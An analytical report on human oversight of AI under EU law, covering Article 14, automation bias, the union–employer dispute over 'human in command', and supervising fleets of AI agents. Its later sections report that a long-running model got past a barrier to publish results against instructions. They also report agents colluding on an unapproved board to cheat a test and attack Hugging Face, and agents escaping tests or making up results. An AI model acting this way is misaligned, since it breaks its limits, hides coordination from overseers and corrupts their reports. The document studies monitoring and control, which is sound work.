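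Laux and Ruschemeier suggest another reply. People can make mistakes by trusting a system too much or too little, yet Article 14 mentions only too much trust. This could reflect a decision to accept some human error as long as power does not shift to the machine, which would be a preference for autonomy even though the article never uses the word. If so, it is a preference for the autonomy of the person overseeing the system, and it does nothing for the picker, who only takes instructions from it.

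Corrêa and colleagues are more concerned with fairness. They argue that human oversight can correct biased outputs, make someone answerable for them and bring empathy into a decision. A teacher who talks to a failing student may discover an undiagnosed learning disability and offer a different form of assessment, whereas applying a fixed standard would only have produced another fail. Under Article 14, the teacher must be able to disregard the system's mark, but the school determines whether she has time to talk to the student. Corrêa and colleagues say the Act only partly supports fairness, and one reason they give is that it lacks provisions on organisational oversight.

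### Automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in its history to explain why legislators singled out automation bias. Providers must deliver systems in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of this bias, but the Act does not explain how. A provider might conclude that a warning in the manual is enough, even if the overseers' working conditions encourage the bias.

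The Act also gives this task to the provider, which can do only part of it. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, fatigue, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions, and the deployer controls most of these. In 2020 the European Commission had argued that each obligation should go to whoever was best placed to address the risk. By that standard, the duty should fall on both. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act can be read that way, because the training and competence that Article 26 requires of overseers should include some preparation for automation bias, which the Act explicitly mentions.

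Laux and Ruschemeier have a similar answer to the charge that awareness of automation bias alone achieves little. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that changes nobody's behaviour should not satisfy it. This interpretation is reasonable but would be hard to enforce. One bad decision does not prove automation bias, because the overseer may have thought the case through and still been wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check, for instance, whether the time stamps on a series of decisions point to lapses of attention.

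Even then the court needs to know what the right decision would have been. In an example from earlier research, a provider treats its hiring software as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the threshold. The deployer may still judge the selection fair because the numbers are so small, and EU discrimination law does not depend on the provider's threshold. If the overseer approves the list, it is unclear whether she deferred to the software or used her own judgment.

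*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has heard about automation bias, has had training and has a stop button. This is cheap, but a firm could pass even if its overseers approve everything. Researchers could instead observe whether overseers detect and correct faulty outputs. This shows whether oversight works, but it takes money and expertise and may need repeating after every software update. Langer and colleagues favour some combination of the two, and warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

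AESIA recommends a forced-error mode, a test that needs fewer resources. The provider builds it in, and the deployer uses it in training, away from real cases. For example, a doctor supervising an insulin pump might receive a proposed dose based on abnormal blood values and have to spot the mistake and enter the right dose. The test measures what overseers do rather than what they have been told. It cannot show how the same doctor behaves at the end of a long shift, when she doesn't know she is being tested.

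Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research and to cover biases other than over-reliance. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake may distrust it even when it is more accurate than they are, so training against over-reliance could make some overseers worse. The standards would not help with systems outside the high-risk category, because Article 14 does not apply to them. A provider can sometimes take its product out of that category through its own assessment, for example because the product is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The reviewer may still defer to the product.

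### When the duties begin

The bans in the original Act have applied since 2 February 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were to follow in August 2026 and August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, credit scoring and education. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. Until December 2027, therefore, the Act does not oblige the invented recruitment firm to give anyone the authority to override its software.

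## How unions and employers came to claim the same principle

Europe's main employer and trade union organisations agreed in June 2020, four years before the EU adopted the AI Act, that people should control AI at work. Their framework agreement on digitalisation included a chapter on keeping the human in control. In January 2025 both sides still favoured human control, but their disagreement over whether it needed new legislation split the Committee. The underlying question was whether being in command includes a say in the decision to introduce AI, or only control over a system that management has chosen.

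### What employers and unions signed in 2020

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) signed the framework agreement on digitalisation for workers, and BusinessEurope, SMEunited and CEEP signed it for private companies, small businesses and public-service employers. They negotiated from June 2019 to March 2020, according to the ETUC's *European Social Partners Framework Agreement on Digitalisation Interpretation Guide* (2022). The expert group had published its guidelines two months before the talks began, and the negotiators repeated its view that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. But they wrote "human in control" rather than "human-in-command", the term the guidelines had defined.

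The agreement is "autonomous", meaning that the signatories' member organisations have to carry it out and that it is not EU law. The European Social Partners (2020) gave their members three years to do this through national, sectoral or company arrangements, and presented the steps on AI as "measures to be considered".

The signatories recommended a joint process in five stages. If a warehouse wanted software to assign tasks to its order pickers, management and the pickers' representatives would first discuss what the software might do. They would then map its benefits and risks for the pickers' skills, working conditions and relations with managers, agree on a strategy, test and adopt specific measures, and monitor the results together. The representatives would receive the information and facilities they needed to take part.

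If a firm followed this process, its workers would have a say before it bought anything. But the signatories also wrote that changes to work organisation should respect "employers' prerogatives", and did not specify what happens if the two sides cannot agree. The warehouse could therefore discuss the software with the pickers and install it without their agreement.

In the chapter on AI, the signatories called for guaranteed human control over machines in the workplace. Firms that introduce AI should assess its risks, including psychological harm and mental fatigue. They should also avoid unfair bias and make the system transparent, with effective oversight. Under the next chapter, on dignity and surveillance, workers can ask for human intervention or contest the decision when a firm uses AI to recruit, assess, promote or dismiss them. If software rates a warehouse picker as slow, for example,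 he could ask a manager to check whether he had been handling the heaviest orders.

### "In control" and "in command"

The agreement does not define "human in control". By itself, the phrase seems narrower than "human in command", which the EESC had stressed in 2017 meant more than technical control. For example, a warehouse manager who can stop the task software is in control of it, even if head office bought it without asking her.

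The agreement as a whole comes closer to Muller's idea than its principle of human control does, because the five-stage process can begin before a firm decides to introduce AI. The signatories made workers' participation part of that process but covered human control in a separate chapter, so employers could accept the principle without accepting that it included participation.

The two phrases later became interchangeable. In a counter-opinion to the EESC's *Pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2025), employers wrote that under the 2020 agreement AI should follow the "human in command principle", although the agreement uses "human in control" there. This may have been a slip, since the same paragraph of the counter-opinion gives the chapter's title correctly. But it makes the unions appear to have accepted the employers' preferred term.

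Unions use both "human-in-control" and "human-in-command". The ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* calls for a directive on algorithmic systems at work to reinforce "the human-in-control principle". IndustriAll Europe, a federation of manufacturing unions, reports that unions want such a directive to ensure "the human-in-command principle". According to CEC European Managers, Lucie Studničná, president of the Committee's Workers' Group, spoke at a conference of a human-in-control approach "that prioritizes worker autonomy". In 2017 the Committee had called much the same thing human-in-command. It is therefore hard to tell what a speaker wants from which phrase they use.

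### A divided Committee

On 22 January 2025 the Committee adopted its opinion on pro-worker AI by 142 votes to 103, with 14 abstentions. The rapporteur was Franca Salis-Madinier, whose 2019 opinion on the ethics guidelines had passed almost unanimously. The Workers' Group had proposed the subject under a title that referred to trade unions' role in preventing harm from AI at work. The Committee merged this proposal with a request from Poland's presidency of the Council. The preparation included two workshops and about 40 experts, according to the minutes of the debate, which the EESC published under the same title as the employers' text.

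Twenty-two members tabled the counter-opinion, which would have replaced the whole opinion. It lost by 112 votes to 136, with 11 abstentions, but the Committee appended it to the opinion because it won more than a quarter of the votes. At least nine members who supported it did not vote against the opinion itself.

By 2025, mostly employers invoked Muller's phrase in the Committee. The minutes record three of the 22 members using it in the debate, and no supporter of the opinion doing so. The majority asked instead that humans "remain in control in all human-machine interactions".

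### The argument for involving workers first

Salis-Madinier argued that AI's effects on work are not fixed in advance. Software that assigns tasks could spare warehouse pickers long walks between shelves, or it could set a pace that makes them run. Much depends on the targets and settings the firm chooses, often before the first shift. An overseer who can override the software acts later, on one instruction at a time, whereas worker representatives who see the plan beforehand can object to the pace it sets for everyone.

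An override also does not help people whose work disappears. *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (2026) quotes a European Parliament report warning that AI may phase out some entry-level jobs. A firm that stops hiring trainees because software does their work has not rejected anyone, so an overseer has no decision to reverse. Anyone who wants to keep those jobs has to object before the firm makes the change.

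The EESC's *Pro-worker AI*, a summary of the opinion's key points, calls for an EU legal instrument to enforce social dialogue, meaning talks between employers and workers' representatives, whenever firms deploy AI. The proposal is modelled partly on the Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law for businesses such as delivery apps. Platforms must have people monitor their automated systems and review significant decisions, and must inform and consult workers. The directive protects a courier directed by an app but not a warehouse picker directed by software, though the two may have much the same complaint. The Committee also wants employers to share their data protection assessments with workers' representatives, as platforms must, and wants stronger consultation rules for high-risk systems.

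Salis-Madinier said that social dialogue was often lacking, according to the EESC. The three years for carrying out the 2020 agreement had ended in June 2023, so she could argue that the voluntary approach had been given time to work. She also wanted to prevent member states from adopting conflicting laws. Another supporter, Giulia Barbucci, argued that a uniform legal framework would give clear guarantees to companies as well as workers.

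The Committee was less convincing when it proposed that providers assess the effect on fundamental rights before anyone deploys a high-risk system. A software company cannot know what targets a particular warehouse will set, so its assessment could miss what matters most to the pickers.

The key points do not give workers a right to refuse a system, and an employer that has to consult can still go ahead with it. The ETUC goes further and wants workers and their representatives to be able to "challenge and overturn" AI decisions that affect their jobs or well-being, and employers to allow for negotiated solutions.

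### The argument for enforcing existing law

The employers replied that workers already have much of the protection the majority wanted. A 2002 directive obliges employers to inform and consult workers on decisions likely to change work organisation substantially. This would cover the warehouse's software if it changed the pickers' jobs enough. A 1989 directive requires employers to assess risks to health and safety. The AI Act covers oversight of high-risk systems and lets member states adopt rules more favourable to workers, while the GDPR allows collective agreements on employees' data. A union that wants more can therefore bargain for it or lobby its own government.

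Timing also favoured the employers. The EU had adopted the AI Act only seven months earlier, and its duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, so it was hard to identify gaps in the law. Mira-Maria Danisman, one of the 22, added that there was little solid data on how workplaces, especially small firms, used AI.

The employers opposed extending the EU's platform rules to every company, because legislators had designed them for one kind of business. They preferred talks that followed national practice and suited each company. In 2023, 8% of EU enterprises used AI, compared with 30.4% of large ones, and the employers feared that more paperwork would hold back small firms in particular. Sophia Reisecker, who spoke against the counter-opinion, blamed a lack of investment instead. She also complained that the employers praised social dialogue without giving practical examples.

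The employers cited an OECD survey in which about 80% of AI users in finance and manufacturing said AI had improved their performance, while 8% said AI had worsened it. These figures support using AI but have little relevance to consultation, because they do not show how much say these workers had.

Some of the employers' legal claims are too strong. Isabel Yglesias, who presented the counter-opinion, spoke of 116 legislative instruments covering AI. In the counter-opinion, 116 is the number of laws in the EU's whole digital agenda, and the employers' list of laws that protect workers has six entries, three of them from 2002 or earlier. The employers also said the GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions in employment, but the prohibition has exceptions.

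The appeal to enforcement has weakened since the vote, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest. The BDA, the German employers' confederation, rejected further EU rules on AI at work in its *Positionspapier zu KI und algorithmischem Management am Arbeitsplatz* (2026). It also supported simplifying existing rules, including through the digital omnibus, the package that postponed the duties. An employer can consistently hold both views, but cannot rely on the postponed duties to protect workers in the meantime.

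### What divides the two sides

Both sides accept that employers should consult workers about major changes, and neither text requires employers to get workers' consent before introducing AI. The practical dispute is therefore narrower than the vote suggests. The two sides disagree over how precisely the duty to consult should specify which documents the pickers' representatives may see, at what stage, and what they can do if the warehouse's managers ignore them.

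The two sides differ more over what being in command means. The employers wrote that EU law on AI already follows the human-in-command principle. In the counter-opinion, the workforce contributes "broad acceptance" and "collaboration" and receives training. If command means the powers in the AI Act, the employers' claim is true almost by definition, and a warehouse satisfies the principle when a competent person can override the software that management chose. But if command includes a warehouse picker's own autonomy, enforcing the Act will not secure it.

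The EESC's reporting on events in February 2025 shows the difference. Cinzia Del Rio, who chaired the section that prepared the opinion, wanted social partners involved in designing and managing algorithms to ensure human control. Yglesias spoke of following the human-in-command principle and said that the existing legal framework would ensure AI's smooth deployment.

The 2017 opinion does not fully support either side. Its version of the principle includes workers' autonomy, which the employers' version leaves out, but it does not give workers a say in whether a firm installs a system.

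An employer could also argue that whoever pays for a system and answers for its accidents should decide whether to use it. This is a good reason to refuse workers a veto, but a much weaker one to refuse consultation, which leaves the decision and the responsibility with the employer. Consultation may also improve the decision, since the pickers know which aisles are too narrow for two trolleys.

### "AI first"

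The Commission's Apply AI Strategy encourages organisations to treat AI as a default option when making strategic decisions, an approach it calls "AI first". The Committee endorsed the strategy on 21 January 2026 and considered this approach necessary for Europe to stay competitive, according to CADE's *EESC supports Commission's Apply AI Strategy to accelerate AI use in Europe* (2026). The Committee also wanted workers, social partners, small firms and civil society to take part in decisions about AI.

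Under "AI first", an organisation can still consider an AI system and reject it, but it has to justify the rejection, whereas Muller had treated the use of AI as an open question. A care home that prefers staff to lifting robots, for example, would have to explain why. Its employees could still object to the robots, but they would be arguing against a presumption in favour of AI that the Committee had accepted.

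### The search for a compromise

On 17 December 2025 Parliament asked the Commission to evaluate existing law and then propose rules on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and assess workers. Six days earlier, business groups had urged Parliament to reject the legislative part of its report in DigitalEurope's *Joint statement on the European Parliament's INL on AI at work* (2025). Governments also disagreed. According to Agence Europe's *Quality jobs, Member States split on need for a new initiative*, Sweden wanted any new law to have clear added value, and Estonia wanted to see the effects of the Platform Work Directive first.

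In March 2026, the Committee adopted *Calidad del empleo y de las condiciones de trabajo* (EESC, 2026), an opinion on job quality that supported Parliament's request. It passed by 157 votes to 77, with 10 abstentions. The opinion made AI's benefits for workers conditional on "the principle of human control", in the words of the English summary (EESC, 2026), and called for involving workers early.

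The employers also got some of what they wanted in the opinion. The Committee acknowledged that existing law has provisions to keep working conditions safe and fair when firms deploy AI, and to involve workers in the process. The 2025 counter-opinion contains almost the same sentence. But the Committee added that enforcement needed strengthening, and it listed workers' participation and effective human review among the possible gaps. It also saw an opportunity to extend the principles of the platform rules to all workers. This compromise may help explain why fewer members voted against the opinion than in 2025.

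In a footnote, the Committee pointed out that software can manage workers without counting as AI under the Act if it only carries out rules that people have written. The Act's oversight duties therefore do not apply when a warehouse sets its pickers' pace with a fixed formula.

The Committee found some protection for autonomy in existing health and safety law. It argued that the risk assessments this law requires cover heavier workloads and reduced autonomy in decision-making, and that employers must address these risks with the participation of workers' representatives or through collective bargaining. This could help a picker whose lack of control over his work is making him ill, but it would do less for a healthy picker who wants a say in how he works.

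## Whether a person can be in command of many AI agents

The recruitment software and the warehouse system in the earlier examples each do one job, which the buyer knows in advance. An AI agent, by contrast, pursues a goal through many steps with little prompting, using tools such as a web browser or a payment system, so a firm can give it a task without deciding how the agent should do it. A firm can also put one employee in charge of many agents. The expert group wrote its 2019 definition of human-in-command for a single AI system, and the definition sets no limit on how many systems one person can command at once.

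### One action every three seconds

Suppose one employee at an online shop supervises 40 AI agents that handle returns. The agents read customers' messages, pay refunds, order replacements and close accounts that look fraudulent. Every hour, each agent takes 30 actions that cost somebody money or change what a customer can do. Together they take 1,200 such actions an hour, or one every three seconds.

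If the supervisor needs a minute to review each action, she can check 60 an hour, or 5% of the agents' actions, if she does nothing else. Checking every action would take 20 people reviewing without a break, and the shop could have those people handle the returns instead.

Even a minute is probably too little time to review an action. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a person approving an agent's action has to keep in mind the agent's goal, its plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong next. The record grows faster than anyone can read it, and reviewers sometimes cannot tell why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan. The agents could instead stop and ask for permission, but people who receive such requests repeatedly stop paying close attention to what they approve. This problem, known as approval fatigue, would set in quickly with a request every three seconds.

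### An estimate from robotics

Researchers who study human–robot teams can estimate how many robots one person can manage. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use the title term for the number of robots one user can operate at once. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) estimate this number from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring the robot back to its best performance.

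fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If the supervisor can leave an agent alone for 12 minutes and each intervention takes two minutes, she can attend to six other agents before the first one needs her again, so she can manage seven. With 40 agents, a full round would take 80 minutes, and each agent would go 78 minutes without attention, six and a half times the 12-minute limit.

| Assumption | Time an agent can be left alone | Time per intervention | Agents one person can manage |
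|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 12 minutes | 2 minutes | 7 |
| The supervisor needs an extra minute to catch up on each agent | 12 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 |
| The shop sets a stricter standard, which halves the time alone | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 |
| More self-sufficient agents | 78 minutes | 2 minutes | 40 |
| Much faster interventions | 12 minutes | About 18 seconds | 40 |

The shop's figures are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the standard of work the shop will accept. Crandall and colleagues also treat the result as an upper bound, because it assumes the robots are identical and independent. Independence means no robot can do another's job and none depends on another's performance. The shop's agents are not independent, since any of them can take any return and they all use the same stock records, so one wrong entry misleads them all.

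If the robots differ, each must be able to wait while the supervisor attends to all the others. So if she can leave one agent for only five minutes, and has time for just two others in those five minutes, her team can have at most three agents.

A supervisor's own judgment further lowers the number of agents she can manage. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. It finds that the two most common models overestimate fan-out, the number of robots one operator can manage, because they treat these times as the same. A supervisor who trusts her agents too much will leave them for an hour when they needed her after 12 minutes. If she trusts them too little and returns every five minutes, she can manage only three agents.

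But fan-out measures how well the machines do their task, and an agent can do its task well while also doing things nobody authorised. It might process returns quickly and accurately, and also close the accounts of customers who complain often. The estimate of seven is therefore a rough limit on how many agents' work the supervisor can manage. Whether she is in command of them depends on which of the three powers she, or someone else at the shop, can still use.

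### Agents that start other agents

The decision about whether and when to use AI seems the easiest to extend to a fleet of agents. The shop's head of customer service can authorise a class of tasks, such as returns of clothing and furniture worth less than €500, without looking at a single return, and this takes no longer for 4,000 agents than for 40.

The difficulty comes when agents split up their work. Suppose an agent dealing with a damaged sofa starts a second agent to argue with the delivery company, and a third to judge from the customer's messages whether she is lying about the damage. The head of customer service authorised refunds but never considered whether software should assess people's honesty, and he might have wanted to leave that to his staff. Muller had said that people should decide, among other things, which tasks to hand over to AI, but here an agent decided.

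The number of agents can also grow without anyone deciding that the supervisor should oversee more of them. If each of the 40 agents starts two more that work at the same pace, the shop has 120 agents taking 3,600 actions an hour, and the supervisor's 60 reviews cover less than 2% of those actions.

The shop could forbid agents to start others, or allow it only for listed tasks and hold each new agent to the same limits as the one that started it. Some building contracts similarly let a builder bring in an electrician but require the client's consent for other subcontractors. Either restriction would make agents less useful, because part of their value is in finding ways of working that nobody listed.

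The head of customer service also has to know what he is authorising. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a study of what EU legislation requires of companies that supply agents, recommends that these companies list every external action an agent can take. If the shop's agents came with such a list, he could see before he authorised them that they were able to start other agents. The study also argues that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace is incompatible with the AI Act's requirements.

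### Written instructions and enforced limits

The shop can tell its agents not to refund more than €200 without asking. It can also set up its payment system to reject any larger refund from an agent, which blocks the refund even if the agent fails to follow the instruction. *AI Agents Under EU Law* likewise treats limits on an agent's privileges as something to enforce outside the model that generates its actions.

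OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model designed to work by itself for very long periods, which the company had made available to some staff. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well as a run went on, although further training helped. In one test, OpenAI had told the model to report its results only inside the company, but the rules of the benchmark it was working on called for publishing them. The model followed the benchmark's rules and got past a technical barrier meant to keep the results in, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused internal use of the model after this and similar incidents.

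The model had two conflicting instructions, as workers often do, and the enforced limit also failed. Enforced limits are still the better protection, but the shop should not assume that a barrier that held for last year's agents will hold for this year's. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers made a similar point after the July attack described below. They say better security controls alone will not prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

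Limits on each action are not enough for a fleet. With a cap of €200 per refund, agents making 1,200 refunds an hour could cost the shop €240,000 in that hour without breaking the rule. An agent could also settle a €450 claim in three payments of €150. The shop therefore needs a cap on what each customer can receive and another on what the whole fleet can pay out in a day. It can also give the agents access to the refund account but not the payroll, and set their passwords to expire when the supervisor goes home. Because such limits work while nobody is watching, setting bounds is the power that remains most effective when a supervisor moves from one agent to a fleet.

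But such limits cover only what someone can specify in advance. A payment system can enforce a limit of €200, but not an instruction to treat customers fairly. The shop could cap the number of accounts its agents close each day, but they could still close the wrong ones.

The Commission's Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026, would give consumers a legal version of this power. People who use an agent to shop would have to choose at the start whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. They could set the criteria, such as a maximum price, and change their choice at any time, according to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). Whatever they had chosen, they would have to confirm any deal that the agent's provider was paid to propose.

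The proposal would let a person decide how far to stay in the loop, which is close to what the expert group meant by setting levels of discretion. It would also require confirmation in the one case where the provider has a reason to steer the purchase. But a shopper who chooses "none" in January and forgets about it could change her mind later, though nothing in particular would prompt her to. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on the text. Because the rules would protect consumers who use agents, they would not help the employee who supervises 40 of them for a shop.

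### Noticing that there is something to stop

To override a fleet of agents, the supervisor must notice the problem and be able to stop every agent and undo their actions. An attack in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to notice the problem.

OpenAI was testing agents in separate sandboxes, closed-off computing environments meant to contain them, but the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave three outside investigators a total of six days of access. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unapproved message board. According to Greenblatt’s (2026) summary of the findings,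 about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat in the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own findings the same day. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended. OpenAI had decided to run the agents, set their bounds and could shut them down, so it formally held all three powers, but for that week it did not know it had a reason to use them. The shop's fleet, running day and night, would take about 200,000 actions in a week.

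The comparison is limited because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, a very different task from handling returns, and because one attack is little evidence of how often fleets go wrong. According to The Decoder, METR has also recorded 44 cases in which large AI companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. These cases show that the attack was not an isolated event, but they can't be used to calculate a rate without knowing how many runs went without incident.

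Once the supervisor notices a problem, she needs a way to stop even the agents she may not know about. A button that halts the 40 agents on her screen could miss any others that those agents have started. Cancelling the passwords that all the agents depend on is more reliable, because even an unlisted agent cannot pay a refund without access to the account. She also has to stop the agents together. If she pauses only one because it is misreading a customer's complaint, another may pick up the same return from the shared list and make the same mistake.

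A sudden stop can also do harm, for instance to customers who have returned goods and are waiting for refunds. The AI Act's requirement that a high-risk system halt "in a safe state" would make sense here, although it doesn't apply to returns. The shop could freeze payments and account closures but let the agents keep answering messages.

Some actions cannot be undone. The shop can reopen an account, but it cannot unsend an email and may never recover a refund. It could hold every refund for an hour before paying it. The supervisor would still review only 5% of the actions, but if she found a pattern of errors, she could cancel the last hour's refunds before they were paid. Customers would wait an hour longer, which few would notice.

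On 16 November 2026, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, whose earlier statement had been the expert group's first theoretical input, issued a joint statement on AI. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), they asked for "meaningful human oversight", and for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards where a use of AI is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The expert group had allowed more testing to make up for less oversight, but these advisers want more of both for agents.

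### The supervisor and her employer

The supervisor holds few of these powers. The head of customer service authorised the agents, and the shop's IT department set the caps. She can reverse a refund during the one-hour delay. She can also press the stop button, provided her manager will not blame her for leaving 40 agents idle and angry customers waiting.

EU law also places responsibility on the employer. In guidelines on the AI Act's transparency rules, published in November 2026, the Commission describes the deployer as the one responsible for deciding to deploy a system and for how it is used. This "does not necessarily require technical control", according to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026). The shop is therefore the deployer even if only the supervisor there knows how to stop the agents.

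This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, because the employer makes the most important decision about the fleet, which is its size. If the shop doubles the fleet to 80 agents, the supervisor's reviews cover 2.5% of the actions instead of 5%, but her job description and formal powers stay the same. The number of agents per person therefore limits her control in its own right, and it is probably the limit that most affects whether she can use her other powers effectively. The shop could set this number before buying the agents by working out how many returns she has to see to notice a fault within a day.

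OpenAI's pause of its long-running model was also an employer's decision. A single member of staff might have stopped using the model, but only the company could withdraw it from everyone, change its safeguards and decide when to restore limited access. The company was clearly exercising the power to decide whether and when to use an AI system, and it did so after use had begun. OpenAI's evaluations before deployment had not revealed the problem, so a decision made only at that stage would have been wrong.

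### The case for command over a fleet

The main reason to think human-in-command could work for fleets of agents is that it has never required anyone to review every decision. The expert group considered human-in-the-loop oversight neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Most people would say that a manager with 40 human employees is in charge of them, even though she does not read all their emails. She decides what they may handle and how much they may refund, listens to complaints, and takes someone off a task when it goes badly.

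Her employees, however, can question an odd instruction and notice one another's mistakes, and they tend to make different mistakes. Forty copies of the same model are likely to share their faults, so all of them may misread the same ambiguous sentence in the returns policy at once. A shared error does more damage but is easier to find, because a supervisor who finds it in one agent has found it in all 40.

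Baum and Laux give a more theoretical version of the argument. They suggest that agents may be too fast, numerous and opaque for people to control by watching them or reviewing their work, but that setting limits in advance may still work. They compare this to emergency braking in a car, which happens too quickly for the driver to correct, although a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The question then becomes whether the range of decisions open to the system was acceptable, rather than whether a particular decision was.

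On this view, the supervisor should spend less of her hour on 60 individual refunds and more on the caps and the returns policy. The shop would still need somebody to look at what the agents do, so that it can adjust the limits based on the results. Baum and Laux leave it to later research to explain more fully how this would work for agents.

### "Any particular situation" and "the system"

Under the 2019 definition, the person in command can decide when and how to use the system "in any particular situation". If a situation is a single return, the supervisor cannot decide each time whether to use AI, because the shop's agents handle 200 returns an hour, assuming six actions per return. If a situation is a type of return, such as furniture damaged in transit, she can easily decide, for instance, that agents will not handle those returns. The wording allows either reading, but only the second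 is practical with many agents.

Even the second assumes that someone can recognise the type of case. Suppose a widow tries to return a coat that her late husband had ordered. The shop's agent asks for the account holder's confirmation, does not get it, and closes the account for suspected fraud. Nobody at the shop had thought of bereaved customers as a type, so no rule covers them. Almost any supervisor would want to handle this case personally, but would learn of it only if the widow complained to a person or something flagged the case. Limits set in advance cannot fill this gap because, as Baum and Laux point out, they shape the process and never a single decision.

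The definition also assumes one identifiable system whose overall activity a person can oversee. The shop's fleet might count as one, but its boundaries shift when agents start other agents or negotiate with the delivery company's agents. In the July attack, the 700 agents that acted together were not a group OpenAI had set up, so someone told to oversee "the system" would probably have looked at each sandbox or at the whole test instead of at that group.

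The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 offer a partial answer. They treat several AI systems as one when their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, this extends to agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, so a company cannot escape the rules by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. Another law firm, Freshfields, notes an exception for parts that are genuinely separable and do only procedural or preparatory work. Having a person involved does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

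Treating a fleet of agents as one system gives the person in command a definite thing to oversee. But the classification depends on the purpose the provider intended, so it works for a fleet that a company assembled to screen job applicants, but not for agents that begin working together in a way nobody intended.

Article 14 would not normally apply to the shop, because handling returns is not among the uses the Act lists as high-risk. However, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system also counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Many agents are sold this way, so the shop might have a high-risk system even if it uses it only for returns.

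Official guidance covers the classification of AI agents in much more detail than their supervision. The AI Act has no separate category for agents, and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. The Commission calls its considerations "only preliminary" and does not discuss how many agents one person may supervise. The draft guidelines do not address that question either, since they deal only with classification. The Commission plans other guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of deployers.

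These arguments suggest that a person can be in command of some fleets of agents but not others. The shop's head of customer service could reasonably claim to be in command if the agents handle only returns, cannot start other agents, have a daily cap on payments and must wait an hour before paying. He would have a much weaker claim if he had told 40 agents to improve customer satisfaction by whatever means they found.

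### Sampling and automated monitors

The supervisor does not have to check every action to learn how well the agents are working. If 1% of their actions are wrong, they make 12 mistakes an hour, and a random sample of 60 actions each hour has about a 46% chance of including at least one. Over an eight-hour day, the chance rises above 99%. But if the agents make a single disastrous mistake in a day, she has only a 5% chance of seeing it. She can therefore use sampling to find out that the agents keep misreading the returns policy, but she will probably miss the widow's case.

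She can also review larger units of work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which an agent finishes a piece of work and presents all of it together. If a complete return takes her two minutes to review, she can check 30 an hour, or 15% of the fleet's work, three times as much as when she checks single actions. She would also see that three payments of €150 belong to the same claim.

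OpenAI also found that each step its long-running model took could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Before restoring limited access, it therefore added an automated monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity.

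This is encouraging, but OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards, and the replays could not reproduce the original sessions exactly. OpenAI also reported seeing no serious circumvention since it restored access several weeks earlier. It published the report on 20 July, the day it traced the attack on Hugging Face to its agents. The report concerned internal use of one model and the attack came out of a test, so the two are consistent. But a company can monitor one group of agents closely and still miss what another group is doing.

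False alarms are a further problem. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the shop's actions is seriously wrong, and that a monitor catches every one but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The supervisor would get about 25 alarms an hour, only one of them real. She could review them in 25 minutes, but after a few days she might well start dismissing them unread. If the monitor flagged 5% of all actions, reviewing the alarms would take her the whole hour. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been tuning them to interrupt less often. This tuning makes it necessary to check that they still catch what matters.

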